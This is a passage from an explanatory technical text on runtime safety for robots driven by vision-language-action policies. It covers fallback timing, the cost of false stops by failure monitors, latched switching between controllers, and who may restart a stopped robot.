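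A recovery deadline shows how long the controller normally needs. How long the robot can afford to wait is a separate question, and on the ground the answer is often a fraction of a second. If $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until harm occurs and $T_{\text{fallback}}$ is the time the fallback takes, the longest permissible wait is

$$T_{\text{wait}} = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{fallback}}$$

The toppling humanoid described earlier hits the ground after 1.1 seconds. If it needs 0.6 seconds to fold into a protective posture, it has 0.5 seconds to try to regain its balance, so a recovery deadline of 0.4 seconds is short enough. If folding takes 0.8 seconds, the robot has to give up after 0.3 seconds and will abandon some recoveries that would have worked. After a hard impact, the robot has no time to wait.

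Engineers face the same problem in runtime assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that inertia and delay can make the trusted controller take over too late to prevent harm. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. Switching at the edge of this set avoids the problem, but it can also take control away from the complex controller when continuing would have been safe.

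*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) searches for the best moment to switch to recovery. It scores each candidate moment by how recoverable the robot is, how much better recovery would be than carrying on, and how abrupt the change would be. It excludes every moment after the robot first leaves the region in which recovery is certified, even if the robot later drifts back in.

Waiting can also make a task failure harder to repair. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), researchers disturbed a simulated arm and then guided its VLA back to a familiar situation. The arm completed 73.3% of its tasks when the recovery started on time and 58.3% when it started 40 steps late.

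### What false stops cost

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks and saved the complete state of the robot and the policy at regular intervals. They then returned to saved moments to try different responses, 128,340 times in total.

The results depended strongly on how the robot responded. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failed attempts included a moment when the robot had at least a 50% chance of succeeding by carrying on. When the robot could also pause, put down what it was holding and pull back before continuing, the number rose to 34. However, an unnecessary fallback can ruin an attempt that could still have succeeded. With deliberately weakened versions of the policy, the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from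 51 of 87 to 41.

The other response was to stop, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that a reset costs as much as ten normal attempts. They then calculated the highest share of successful attempts, $f^*$, that a monitor may interrupt before it does more harm than good:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c_t\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor catches, and $c_t$ is the cost of one time step. A failed attempt lasts $T_f$ steps and the alarm comes at step $t_d$, so the numerator includes the time saved by stopping early. The denominator is the cost of a false stop, which is the cost of the reset ($\Delta$) plus the cost of a new attempt ($C_{\text{never}}$).

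For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has stopped moving caught 88% of the failures, on average 87 steps before they would have timed out. To do no worse than never intervening, it could interrupt at most 1.0% of the successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.3%. Even for a detector that recognized every failure immediately, the limit would be only about 3%. Triggering the pause-and-retreat manoeuvre instead of a reset made the monitors' net loss 3 to 13 times smaller, but it didn't clearly make any of them better than never intervening.

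Those figures are a strong argument against full resets for ordinary task failures. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because every failure in the study was an attempt that ran out of time, and the calculation left out broken objects and injuries. If each failure also caused damage as bad as one reset, and an alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the monitor could interrupt about 11% of successful attempts, instead of 1%, and still be worth using. The observed rate of 7.3% would then be acceptable.

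People may also respond to false stops by bypassing or weakening the check. A survey of metalworking firms, published by the German accident insurers in 2006, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on machines at least some of the time. The survey covered guards and switches on conventional machines, which people bypass for many reasons, including awkward access during set-up. A learned monitor that interrupts work several times an hour gives them another reason to bypass it. Developers sometimes weaken a check themselves because they fear false alarms, as Uber did with its one-second delay in Tempe.

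### Who may restart the robot

If a robot resumes its policy as soon as its check stops firing, it can switch back and forth between the policy and its fallback at the edge of the safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls such a fallback unlatched. A latched fallback stays active until a further condition is met. The aircraft system Auto GCAS, for instance, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, then returns control to the pilot. Other systems require a person to assess the problem or supervise a restart of the computer.

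*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses different conditions for switching to a trusted controller and for switching back to the complex one. If its decision program runs every 0.1 seconds, the trusted controller takes over when the robot could leave the safe region within 0.2 seconds. The complex controller regains control only in a smaller, safer region, from which it can't cause harm before the next decision. The gap between the two boundaries prevents rapid switching.

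For a robot near people, the right condition depends on why it stopped. The following division is a suggestion based on these principles:

| Reason for the stop | Who restarts the robot | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered the protective field | The safety controller | The field is clear, and nobody could be hidden inside it |
| A monitor predicted task failure | The robot, for a limited number of attempts | The policy has a new image and starts slowly |
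| The robot touched or trapped a person | A trained person beside the robot | The person is free, and somebody has found the cause |
| A sensor or computer failed | A technician | The technician has repaired the fault and tested the stop |
| A humanoid fell | A technician | The technician has inspected its joints and battery |

Anyone who restarts a robot by hand should stand outside its reach with a full view of the area. Resetting the check and starting the motion should be separate actions, so that pressing one button can't set the arm moving while a colleague is still inside the area.

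When a check stops a robot run by a VLA, the software should also discard the rest of the current action chunk. The VLA chose those actions from a picture taken before the stop, and somebody may since have moved the cup or put a hand where it stood. The software should then take a new picture, generate a new chunk and test it before the motors move.

Engineers can test these responses by interrupting the robot at random points in its task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends comparing what the robot does with the approved response for that point, and recording how quickly the order reaches the motors and who approved the response. Such a test might reveal that a robot stops safely with an empty gripper but tips over with a full one.
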